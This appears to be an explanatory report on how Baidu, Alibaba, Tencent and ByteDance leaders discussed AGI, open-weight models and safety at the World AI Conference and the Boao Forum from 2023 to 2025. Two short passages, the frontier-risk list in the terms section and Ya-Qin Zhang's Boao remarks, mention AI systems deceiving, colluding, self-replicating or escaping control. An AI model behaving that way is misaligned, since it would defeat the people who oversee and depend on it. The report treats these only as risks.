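# What leaders of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu said about AI safety, AGI and open models at the World AI Conference and the Boao Forum, 2023–2025

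## The two conferences and who spoke for the four companies

The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai and the Boao Forum for Asia on the southern island of Hainan are annual events where Chinese technology executives talk about AI in front of officials and foreign guests. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu build four of China's main families of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and image generators. Leaders of three of these companies spoke at WAIC between 2023 and 2025, but press coverage of Boao hardly mentions them. Much of what they said was about selling AI to businesses, but some of it was about whether and when machines will match humans in general ability, whether companies should let anyone download their models, and how to keep AI safe.

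### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Speakers use the term loosely, so a company leader's forecast of AGI means little without that leader's own definition. *熬夜分析市场的事，就交给大模型吧* (Zhang and Xu, 2023), a page of reports in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, described two camps at WAIC 2023. One thought that ChatGPT might have opened a path to general AI. The other thought it was too early to say so, and that AI's success would depend on its use in particular settings. Most of the speakers on the opening day leaned to the second view. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that general AI existed, arguing that all intelligence is specialised.

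A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Chinese speakers usually call such models "open source" (开源), though a company can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface.

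Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more specific list during WAIC 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the list covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems.

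### WAIC and its political rise

WAIC, where AI companies present their chatbots, has run every year since 2018. The Shanghai city government sponsors it with national bodies. In 2023, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023), these were the economic planning commission, the ministries for industry and for science, the national academies of science and engineering, the national association for science and technology, and the internet regulator, which polices online content in China.

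The trade fair had just over 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 800 companies on 70,000 square metres, according to *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional history of the event. In 2026 it had more than 1,100 on over 100,000 square metres, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026).

WAIC drew more senior officials over time. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023) named the city's party secretary and mayor as the leading officials at the 2023 opening. In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the conference's name, and Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, attended that year and again in 2025. Concordia AI noted that no one of his rank had attended before 2024.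 In July 2026 President Xi Jinping gave his first WAIC keynote, in which he endorsed open source, among other things, as Cao (2026) reported in *Heat, hardware and high stakes at China's biggest World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Yao (2026), in *Beyond the AI Race*, describes WAIC as having gradually changed from an industry event into a high-level international platform.

This affects how to interpret executives' remarks there. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, attended in 2026 and wrote about it in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Sacks observed that officials on stage use careful language to signal policy, and that companies interpret these signals and may gain from following them. Executives who spoke in 2023 had the city's leaders in the audience. From 2024, they spoke at a conference that the premier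 had just opened, which gave them a stronger reason to stay close to the official line.

### Keynotes, panels and company events

Sessions at WAIC differ considerably in importance. The 2023 programme followed a "1+1+2+10+N" formula, with an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions on technology and industry, ten themed forums and an open-ended number of smaller ones. In 2024 the three main forums covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. In 2025, according to Concordia AI, the Main Forum was in effect an extension of the opening ceremony, backed by several ministries. Two plenaries, one on science and one on development and safety, had the same rank, and more than 100 smaller forums made up the rest.

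A keynote speaker at a main forum can make an uninterrupted argument to officials and the national press. On a panel, the moderator sets the subject, and newspapers tend to quote only a sentence or two from each guest. At its own side event, a company picks the speakers and the subject, which is usually its products. For example, Li (2025), in *2025WAIC丨腾讯AI应用全景图亮相,混元3D世界模型首发即开源*, reported that Tencent's forum on 27 July 2025 launched a model that generates 3D worlds, a software platform for robots and several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A governance forum met that same afternoon at Alibaba's riverside site in Shanghai, according to Tsinghua University's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but Alibaba did not state a position by providing the venue.

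The four companies seldom got the top speaking slots. Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) covered the 2023 opening ceremony speaker by speaker, from Elon Musk to the founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, and named nobody from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. The clearest exception was Baidu's founder Robin Li, who spoke at the main forum on industrial development in 2024.

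### The Boao Forum

The Boao Forum is older and much broader. Representatives of 26 countries founded it in 2001 as a non-governmental, non-profit organisation, and its conference each March deals mainly with trade, growth and diplomacy in Asia. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *在博鳌,透过四大关键词解读"亚洲力量"* that the 2025 meeting lasted four days and drew almost 2,000 delegates from more than 60 countries and regions. AI was one of the meeting's four main themes, according to Beijing Review's *Boao Forum discusses how countries and enterprises should approach AI* (2025).

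Most of the AI discussion at Boao takes place on panels, and academics dominate the coverage. *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (Cheng, 2024), in *China Daily*, quoted the AI researchers Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell and one company representative, Liu Cong of the speech-technology firm iFlytek. It mentioned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance only as companies "scrambling" to build models. A year later, *AI advances not domain of single player* (Cheng, 2025) quoted only academics. Boao is still open to big technology companies. In 2026, just after the period this report covers, Alibaba vice-president Xiang Huangmei said at a roundtable there that 4 million people over 60 had used Qwen to order food for the first time during the Spring Festival holiday (Li, 2026, *Business leaders call for embrace of smart tech*).

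### The companies and their speakers

Job titles at these companies change often, so each title below includes the date of its latest source. With a few exceptions, the speakers do not build the models themselves.

**Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen, short for Tongyi Qianwen. It released the first Qwen models in 2023 and had published more than 300 open models by late 2025, with over 600 million downloads, according to China Daily (2025). Its regular speaker at WAIC is Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of the cloud business. He spoke there in July 2023 about ModelScope, the company's model-sharing community (Longport, 2023), and defended open source at a sub-forum the next July (Longport, *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren*, 2024). He still held the post in July 2025, when China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) quoted him and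 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, on open models.

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, is a borderline case because in 2024 he also headed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. He told WAIC that applications lagged behind the available models, models behind computing power, and computing power behind energy. The *Wenhui Bao* article *打通堵点，AI产业化成更大增量* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) listed his institute post before his Alibaba one.

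**ByteDance** owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. Its research team and its models are both called Seed, and the models power the chatbot Doubao. Slides from February 2026 by ByteDance engineer Youjie Li present Seed 2.0 as the current model. The obvious choice of public speaker is Tan Dai, who was president of the company's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, in 2026, according to Cheng's profile in the business magazine *KrASIA*, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*. No remark by Tan or by anyone from Seed at WAIC or Boao has turned up. ByteDance is also missing from two lists of WAIC exhibitors that include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, although neither list claims to be complete. China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) named nine Chinese companies with new models on show at WAIC 2024, and Yuan named 17 firms for 2025.

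**Tencent**, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan. Liu Yuhong led the Hunyuan model in 2024, when Yangfan Chuhai ran an interview with him. In May 2025 the company split the work between a department for language models and one for multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text, according to the business school IMD. Liu may therefore no longer lead the research. Tencent's senior public figure is Dowson Tong, who was still head of the cloud and industry group in January 2026, when Tencent Cloud publicised his remarks at Davos. At WAIC 2023 he urged businesses to build their own small models on top of models designed for their industry. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud who also runs its YouTu research lab, spoke in 2024 and 2025.

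**Baidu**, the search company, makes ERNIE (文心, Wenxin in Chinese) and launched the chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023. In the coverage of WAIC from 2023 to 2025, it is the only one of the four companies whose founder argued its case in person. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had spoken with Elon Musk there in 2019, as Yuan recalled. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was chairman and chief executive when he spoke in 2024, and still chief executive in 2025, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. Wang Haifeng, then Baidu's chief technology officer, presented a plan in 2023 modelled on chip foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs. Baidu would use its computing power and large general model to build custom models for industries that could not afford to train their own.

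Tong, Zhou, Wu and Ye all worked for cloud businesses, which earn money by renting computers and models to companies. That partly explains why so many speeches dealt with adoption by industry.

| Venue and year | Alibaba | ByteDance | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC 2023 | Zhou Jingren, cloud technology chief: model-sharing community | none found | Dowson Tong, cloud head: models for single industries | Wang Haifeng, technology chief: custom industry models |
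| WAIC 2024 | Zhou Jingren: open source. Wang Jian, cloud founder: computing and energy | none found | Wu Yunsheng, cloud vice-president: use in industry. Jiang Jie, vice-president: models as infrastructure (venue unclear) | Robin Li, founder and chief executive: applications, closed models, agents |
| WAIC 2025 | Ye Jieping, cloud vice-president, and Zhou Jingren: open models (venue unclear for both) | none found | Cai Guangzhong, vice-president: useful products. Wu Yunsheng: agent platforms. Zhang Zhengyou, chief scientist: robots | not checked |
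| Boao 2023 | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Boao 2024 | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Boao 2025 | none found | none found | none found | none found |

An executive may have spoken even where the entry is "None found". A single WAIC has more than 100 forums, so an executive can easily give a talk that no newspaper covers. The blanks for ByteDance and for Boao are based on thin coverage. "Not checked" means that whether anyone spoke is still an open question.

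The table deliberately excludes Ya-Qin Zhang and the executives of Ant Group. Zhang was once Baidu's president, but he spoke at Boao in March 2025 as dean of a Tsinghua University institute. Chen and colleagues reported that he warned there that AI might escape control or fall into the wrong hands, and proposed red lines such as a ban on agents that copy themselves. Counting him would credit Baidu with a concern about frontier risk that its serving leaders may not share. Ant Group, the payments company, is an affiliate of Alibaba with its own management and its own model, BaiLing. Its chairman, Jing Xiandong, and its vice-president, Xu Peng, both appeared at WAIC 2024, but neither spoke for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Xu called models that handle several kinds of data the "right path" to AGI.

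### What the record leaves out

Full transcripts are rare. The closest to one for these companies is Tong's *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (2023), which Tencent describes as an edited version that includes earlier comments. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *What they say at WAIC 2025* (2025) shows speakers' remarks only as images. Even the premier's full speech that year was not published.

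Published versions of Tong's keynote differ. Zhang and Xu's page quotes him as saying that a general model can solve 70 to 80 per cent of the problems across 100 settings. According to another article on the same page, he warned that the remaining 20 per cent easily goes wrong and causes chaos. In Tencent's own text, general models solve "up to 80 percent" of problems but often fail to meet a company's needs in full. That text omits the warning about chaos, his sharpest reported comment on error.

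Most of the coverage comes from state or party media, including *China Daily*, *Huanqiu* and *Wenhui Bao*, which favour launches and agreement over awkward questions. The *South China Morning Post* is often a useful check, but Alibaba has owned it since 2016. Some English versions are machine translations, so their exact wording may not be the speaker's.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and can refer to censorship of content, cybersecurity or frontier risk. When Tong in 2023 listed *anquan* among the things a business should weigh, he meant protecting its data from leaks with encryption and access controls. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in DigiChina's collection that "controllable" (可控) may likewise refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An executive who promises "safe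 and controllable" AI in Shanghai may mean any of these, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the speech.

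## Robin Li's case for applications, closed models and a distant AGI

At WAIC's main forum on industrial development on the evening of 4 July 2024, Baidu's founder Robin Li criticized China's AI companies for racing to build base models, the large general models that other products run on, while neglecting the products. He said a base model without applications was worthless, whether its developer published it or kept it closed. The most detailed account of the speech is Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), which uses the Chinese form of his name.

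### The 2024 speech

Zhou and colleagues reported Li as saying that the "war of a hundred models", the rush to build rival systems in China, had helped the country catch up with the best foreign models but had wasted a huge amount of computing power. He had been making this complaint since November 2023, when he said in Shenzhen that many of China's 200-plus models had little use and that people used ERNIE far more, according to Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*. Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*, pointed out that Baidu had released its own latest model only a month before.

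Baidu already had a large model and stood to gain if others stopped building them, so the complaint suited it whether or not it was right. The complaint looks weaker in hindsight because the start-up DeepSeek came out of the same crowded field, and by March 2025 Baidu had put DeepSeek's R1 model into its own search engine, according to Fortune (2025).

Li also warned of a "super app trap", the belief, left over from the smartphone era, that an app succeeds only if a billion people use it every day. He preferred "super capable" tools that bring an industry large gains, even if few people use them. This was a change of emphasis from six weeks earlier, when he had been asking in Paris what kind of AI app could reach 100 million users. He now favoured agents, which he considered the easiest AI applications to build. Liu (2024) reported in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*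 that Li expected more than a million agents, in fields from healthcare to agriculture.

His best example was a parcel service whose customers could book a delivery with one picture or one sentence, which cut the time per order from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. The model also settled more than 90 per cent of after-sales problems. At Baidu, he said, AI had written about 30 per cent of the code, and programmers accepted just over 44 per cent of the coding tool's suggestions. These figures come from Baidu, which sells the products, and faster booking does not show how much money the courier saved.

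Li's largest number needs correcting in Liu's account, which says ERNIE Bot had 500 million daily users, up from 200 million two months earlier. Sina Technology and Chen's *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* both gave these figures as daily calls, meaning requests to the model. One person can make many calls in a day, and a company's software can make thousands automatically, so the number of calls doesn't show how many people used ERNIE Bot.

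Other figures confirm that these were calls. *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (Fan, 2024) gives the chatbot's total users since launch as 200 million in May 2024. Huanqiu's *百度文心大模型技术再升级* (2024) reports that it still had only 430 million users in November, against 1.5 billion daily calls. Yicai, which had published the figure of 500 million users, itself referred to calls in August. Its article *Ernie Chatbot Use Soared 12-Fold in First Half, Baidu's Robin Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports about 200 million calls a day in April and more than 600 million by August.

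Li told WAIC that the rise in calls proved real demand. But some of the increase may have come from Baidu's own search engine, where the share of result pages with AI-generated content rose from 11 per cent in mid-May to 18 per cent by August.

### The argument for closed models

The speech came during a public dispute over open models. In April 2024 Li had told Baidu staff that open models mattered little. That same month Zhou Hongyi, head of the cybersecurity firm 360, called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

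At WAIC, Li first distinguished open code from open weights. Programmers can read the code of an open program such as the operating system Linux, fix it and send back their improvements. Someone who downloads a model gets a mass of numbers without knowing what data produced them, and so cannot improve the model in the same way. The user must also do further training and "security alignment" (the Chinese word is probably *anquan* again, so Li may have meant content control as much as safety).

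Li also said that a closed model is more capable than an open one of the same size. An open model must therefore be larger to match it, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. He added that a company that adapts an open model ends up with an isolated copy, which misses later upgrades and cannot share computing power with other users. He concluded that open models were useful for research and teaching, but that closed models do better in a competitive business.

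In an internal speech that Sina obtained that September, Li said ERNIE kept its chips busy more than 90 per cent of the time because many customers used them at once, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). He doubted that a company running its own copy of an open model could keep its chips nearly as busy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of this argument combine. Suppose a machine costs 36 yuan an hour, and a model with 50 billion parameters produces 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on it. In an hour of constant work it produces 3.6 million tokens, at 10 yuan per million. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly twice the arithmetic for each token, so the same machine produces 500 tokens a second, at 20 yuan per million, and each answer takes twice as long. The machine costs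 just as much when it is idle, which gives:

cost per million tokens = 10 yuan × (parameters ÷ 50 billion) ÷ share of time in use

| Model | Who uses the machine | Time in use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 50 billion parameters | many customers | 90% | 11 yuan |
| Open, 100 billion parameters | one company | 30% | 67 yuan |
| Open, 100 billion parameters | many customers | 90% | 22 yuan |
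| Open, 50 billion parameters | many customers | 90% | 11 yuan |

On these numbers, the company with its own open model pays six times as much as Baidu's customer. Size accounts for a factor of two and idle time for a factor of three.

The weakest part of Li's case is his claim that closed models are stronger at equal size. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable, so Li needed another reason why open models would be worse. He had given one in April, when he said that closed models earn the money that pays for computing power and talent. Liu (2024), in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*, also reported his evidence, which was that the best models in both China and the United States were closed. That shows who had spent the most, but it does not compare models of equal size. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison because developers of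 closed models often keep the size secret.

His own example at WAIC has a similar flaw. He said a novel-writing service got better results after it moved from an open model to a lightweight one and then to ERNIE 4.0, Baidu's flagship. The gain may have come from using a bigger or newer model.

Larger models cost more to run if they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models avoid this with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Baidu later published models of this kind. *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 AI models to global developers* (2025) lists models with up to 424 billion parameters in total and up to 47 billion active at once. The amount of computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, although the machines must still hold every parameter in memory. An open model can therefore be much larger than a closed rival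 and still be cheap to run.

Li's argument about idle machines was stronger. A company that buys chips to run its own copy of a model and uses them for a few hours a day wastes most of the money. But sharing machines avoids this waste, and a cloud company can run an open model for thousands of customers just as it runs a closed one. Baidu did something similar when it put R1 into its search engine.

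He was also right about the missing training data, but this does not favour closed models, whose customers get neither the data nor the weights. Upgrades are a nuisance for anyone who has adapted an open model, since they may have to redo the work for each new version. Li made a good case against small companies running their own models, but a poor one against open weights.

### "More than 10 years away"

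At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 22 May 2024, six weeks before WAIC, Li said that many people expected AGI in two or five years, but "I think [it] is more than 10 years away". He defined AGI as AI as smart as a human, and said that the most powerful models were far from that and that nobody knew how to get there. He also complained that the technology was improving too slowly. The fullest quotation is in a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area.

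The estimate fits well with putting applications first. A company that expected human-level AI in two years might sensibly spend everything on the next model, even if that made today's products obsolete. With more than ten years to wait, it has to earn money from the models it already has. Li told the same audience that he cared less about the release of GPT-5 than about applications that could make full use of existing models. He also argued that work on applications would improve the base models, as Yicai reported.

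Li offered little support for the number, however. Not knowing how to build AGI makes its date uncertain, but not necessarily distant. A long wait for AGI also suited Baidu, which was selling applications.

Li's estimate puts AGI after May 2034, which in late 2026 looks too late by his own definition. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some things that people find easy, so whether they count as human-level depends on how much unevenness one allows. But "far from that" no longer describes them, and another seven and a half years seems a long time at the present pace.

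Li has since gone from doubting that AGI will arrive soon to doubting the concept itself. In a November 2025 interview with *Time*, published in January 2026 as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), he said he was "not even convinced" that AGI existed, if it meant one model that is better than anyone at everything, and that he did not think about it much. Campbell contrasted American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI with China's policy of spreading AI through society. Li agreed that the American mainstream saw AGI that way, but said China had factories to run at low cost and wanted AI for that.

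That is a far higher standard than the one he used in Paris. An AI could be as smart as a human and still be far from outperforming every specialist at every task, so his later doubt does not support his earlier estimate. He also did not speak for all of China's developers. Chen's report on WAIC 2024 described the start-up StepFun as aiming for AGI with trillion-parameter models, and Alibaba also has AGI ambitions.

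In the September 2024 internal speech, Li himself had described something very like AGI. He expected AI to pass through three stages: a "copilot" whose work a person checks, then an agent that uses tools and corrects itself, and finally an "AI worker" that does mental and physical work independently, as a human would. He gave no date for the final stage.

### Baidu publishes its weights

That internal speech was also Li's last strong defence of closed models before DeepSeek's rise. He told staff that the differences between models would grow and that test scores did not show how large they already were. Sun took this to mean that Chinese models would fall further behind OpenAI's, but the published text refers to models in general. Li also said that a company that stayed even six months ahead of its rivals might win 70 per cent of the market.

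DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and according to Beijing Review it rivalled leading American chatbots on several benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Li's tone had softened by 11 February, when he spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said that open models had gained ground by speeding up adoption, and that the cost of large models had fallen by more than 90 per cent within a year (World Governments Summit, *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap*, 2025). He still insisted that companies "cannot stop investing" (Lim, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*, 2025).

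Three days later Baidu announced that it would open its next ERNIE model from 30 June, which RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025) described as a major shift in strategy. Li explained the decision later that month. He said that DeepSeek had taught Baidu that opening a model greatly speeds its spread, that Baidu wanted customers to be able to try ERNIE 4.5 more easily, and that the company was confident in the model. Li Dan (2025), in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*, also reports that Robin Li repeated his WAIC claim that a base model, open or closed, becomes valuable only by solving real problems on a large scale.

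Baidu cut its prices over the same months. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it made its chatbot free and, after launching ERNIE 4.5 and the reasoning model X1 in March, released faster versions of both at prices 80 per cent lower.

Shen Dou, a Baidu executive vice-president, told the Boao Forum late that March that Chinese companies were showing how "industry-specific applications can drive efficiency, sustainability and scalable impact", according to Beijing Review. This was a milder version of Li's argument. The magazine described the mood at the forum as shifting from AI's promise to its risks. The one sentence it quoted from Shen does not mention AGI or open weights. No remarks by Li at Boao from 2023 to 2025 have been found.

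Baidu released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June 2025, as scheduled, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

Li never said that his cost argument had been wrong, and the reasons he gave were about marketing. He told Campbell that an open model gets more attention and more people willing to try it, but that openness is not "the key for value creation". He said the best model was whichever suited the application, open or closed. This is consistent with what he had always said about applications, because if the model alone is worth nothing, a company loses little by giving it away. But he gave up the claim that a closed model is the better choice for nearly every business.

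### Agents and the bubble

In May 2026 Li proposed a new measure of progress, "daily active agents". He argued that token counts measure how much a model runs and what that costs, but not how much work it completes. The same objection applies to the daily calls he cited at WAIC in 2024 as proof of demand.

His new measure has problems too. A columnist pointed out in TMTPost's *WAIC 2026：百度、华为和阶跃，都在争夺AI的定义权* (2026) that a company that splits one job among 100 small agents scores 100 times higher than a company that gives the job to one good agent. The research firm IDC backed the idea at WAIC 2026 with a forecast that active agents would grow from 28.6 million in 2025 to 2.2 billion in 2030, but it had published that forecast in January without using Baidu's term. By mid-July Baidu had not published its own count. Li said the next 12 months would test the measure.

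Li was gloomier on 17 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen. He said that AI had not raised revenue or profit much at most companies, and that unless this changed, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality", according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). A year earlier, he had told Campbell that he considered the industry unhealthy because chips captured most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much as chips, and applications even less.

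At WAIC in 2024 he had said that applications were not far away. Now he said that they had spread less than expected, and he blamed the way companies organise work. He argued that electric motors added little to economic output until factories had assembly lines to use them. The Paper's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026) reported that he proposed loosening the boundaries between jobs, writing down what experienced staff know so that AI can use it, and connecting the steps of a task from start to finish.

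The analogy may be right, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, since any disappointing result can be blamed on slow customers. Baidu's own results did not yet offer much support for it. The day before he spoke, the company had reported its sixth straight quarter of falling revenue, according to ifeng's *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026). Its cloud business had nearly doubled over the year, and a growing share of its profit came from renting out AI chips, the layer where Li had said too much of the value was going.

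## Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance on open weights and AGI

Alibaba began publishing Qwen's weights nearly two years before Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, Zhou Jingren, defended the policy at a WAIC sub-forum on 5 July 2024, the day after Robin Li argued for closed models at the same conference. Tencent's speakers said little about openness at WAIC, although the company published many models. Nobody from the three companies is known to have given a date for AGI at either conference.

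### Alibaba's case

Alibaba launched its Tongyi family of models at WAIC in 2022 and promised to open the core ones. It published the first Qwen weights on 3 August 2023, for two models of 7 billion parameters each. Alibaba was the first of China's technology giants to do this, according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). The models were free for researchers and for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users, a limit that excluded Alibaba's largest rivals.

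Zhou argued in 2024 that few developers or small companies can afford to train a large model and keep it up to date, so most need one they can adapt. According to Longport, he said that Alibaba's open models had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 and overtaken many closed ones. If so, users gave up little quality by choosing the open models.

Openness also gives Alibaba free labour. Developers adapt Qwen to new languages and industries at their own expense, and the tools they write for it make the next version easier to adopt. By late 2025, outsiders had made 170,000 models from Alibaba's, according to China Daily. Even a direct rival, ByteDance Seed, has published research models built on three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

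Alibaba hopes to earn its money back by renting out computing power. In August 2023 Daniel Zhang, then its chairman and chief executive, said the best way to profit from AI was to have every AI company and every model running on Alibaba's cloud, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Cloud Vows to Bet on AI Revolution*. Alibaba can make money from a competitor's model if customers run it on Alibaba's cloud, which helps explain why ModelScope, its model-sharing site, also carries models from ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Zhou called the site "neutral" and non-profit at its developer conference in June 2025, as the Huanqiu journalist Li (2025) reported in *魔搭社区2周年*.

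Zhou said at WAIC in 2024 that downloads of Qwen had doubled in two months to more than 20 million, and that customers of Bailian, the service that sells access to Qwen and other models, had grown from 90,000 to 230,000. *Alibaba Cloud’s Model Studio Tops 200,000 Registrations* (2024), published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, gives a lower figure and counts registrations, which may not be paying customers. Alibaba had cut the price of a flagship model by 97 per cent that May, and Zhou linked the new customers to the cuts. The growth in customers is therefore better evidence for the appeal of low prices than for that of open weights.

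Zhou and his colleagues are not known to have said much at WAIC about access for poorer countries. Elsewhere in 2024, Zhou said that Qwen handled many languages and did particularly well in South-East Asia, according to Xinhua Silk Road. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, went further in March 2026. In an interview published by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), he said that what mattered was which country contributed more to the world through AI, and that China's open-source approach put it in a good position. He gave the interview during the annual session of China's top political advisory body, of which he was a member.

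One good argument for open models, though Alibaba seldom made it, is that a university in a poor country can adapt one to a language that no foreign company would bother with, and no foreign company can later switch it off. But a university without its own chips would have to rent them, perhaps from Alibaba, to run the model.

On 27 July 2025, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, repeated the 2022 promise at the company's WAIC forum on AI agents. He said Qwen now had open models of every size and type and had broken the technical barrier between open and closed models. Li (2025), in *【2025WAIC】阿里云叶杰平:承诺将核心模型开源开放*, put Qwen's total downloads at over 400 million and said it had passed Meta's Llama as the world's largest family of open models. Downloads are a loose measure, since one company may download the same model many times.

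Ye overstated how open Alibaba was. The company gave away very good models, but its best, Qwen-Max, was available only through its paid service. Qwen-Max had matched GPT-4 Turbo on a Chinese leaderboard in 2024.

### Tencent and ByteDance

In his 2023 WAIC keynote, Tencent's cloud chief Dowson Tong presented industry models that businesses could train further on their own data and run privately. He did not mention open weights. His example was a travel company's customer-service robot that plans holidays and supplies booking links. This arrangement gives customers two of the main benefits of an open model, their own version and control over their data, without Tencent publishing the weights. Robin Li's later warning about isolated copies that miss upgrades also applies to these private versions.

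In July 2024 Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, compared general models to water and electricity, saying businesses would draw on them as needed and combine them with smaller models. This arrangement would work equally well with closed models. *走进“机器外脑”时代 2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), a Tencent Research Institute report from the same month, came closer to Alibaba's view. It listed open sharing as one of ten trends and credited it with cutting costs and widening access. Wu Yunsheng, who spoke at WAIC that year, sat on the report's editorial board. It is unclear whether Tencent launched the report at the conference.

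Tencent was bolder in its releases than in its speeches. It published five models for making 3D images in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Tencent expands AI push with open-source 3D generation tools*, and released its 3D world model openly at its WAIC forum that July. By then it had open models for text, images, video and 3D. Outsiders had downloaded the 3D models more than 2.3 million times and built about 3,000 models on the image and video ones. Before this, Tencent had "kept a low profile" in large models for years, according to KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases* (2025). Because Tencent is a games company, it may gain more than most when outsiders improve a free 3D model.

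At that forum Cai Guangzhong, another vice-president, said the industry would move from "good technology" to "good products". Tencent had followed Alibaba in releasing open-weight models, but its speakers' emphasis on products was closer to Robin Li's.

ByteDance's leaders are not known to have spoken at WAIC or Boao, and the company had no stand at WAIC in 2025 or 2026, according to TMTPost. On 20 August 2025, less than a month after that year's WAIC, ByteDance published Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter language model, under a licence that allows commercial use. AI小小将 (2025), in *超过Qwen,字节首次开源大模型Seed-OSS*, called it ByteDance's first open large language model. It came two years after Alibaba's first.

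ByteDance still earned its AI revenue by selling access to models. Tan Dai, head of its cloud arm, launched new versions of the Doubao models at a company event on 30 July 2025 and said that software now carries out tasks itself (Zhang, 2025, *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades*). Tan sets an ambitious sales target each January and usually raises it by midyear (Cheng, 2026). Publishing one mid-sized model did not threaten that business and does not show that ByteDance's leaders agreed with Zhou.

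The companies' model developers may have said more on these topics than their business executives. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, and Yao Shunyu, a senior Tencent researcher, both spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). It is still unclear whether Lin, or Wu Yonghui of ByteDance's Seed team, ever spoke at WAIC or Boao.

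Boao adds almost nothing on openness, apart from Ya-Qin Zhang's praise, as an academic, for DeepSeek's open model in March 2025, which Huanqiu reported.

### What they said about AGI

Speakers from these companies mostly left AGI out of their WAIC speeches. Tong said in 2023 that the "ultimate goal" of AI was to serve industries, people and society. Cai said in 2025 that AI was an innovation on the scale of the industrial revolution but still at an early stage, without describing later stages. Tencent's 2024 trends report, however, said that alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, mattered both for selling products and for the future of AGI.

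Speakers at the conference were free to discuss AGI. Yan Junjie, founder of the start-up MiniMax, told the main forum in 2025 that AGI would surely be achieved, according to GMT8 Press's *MiniMax founder Yan Junjie* (2025). Start-ups have to persuade investors that their models will one day be worth far more than they are now, whereas the cloud executives were talking to customers who wanted products that worked that year.

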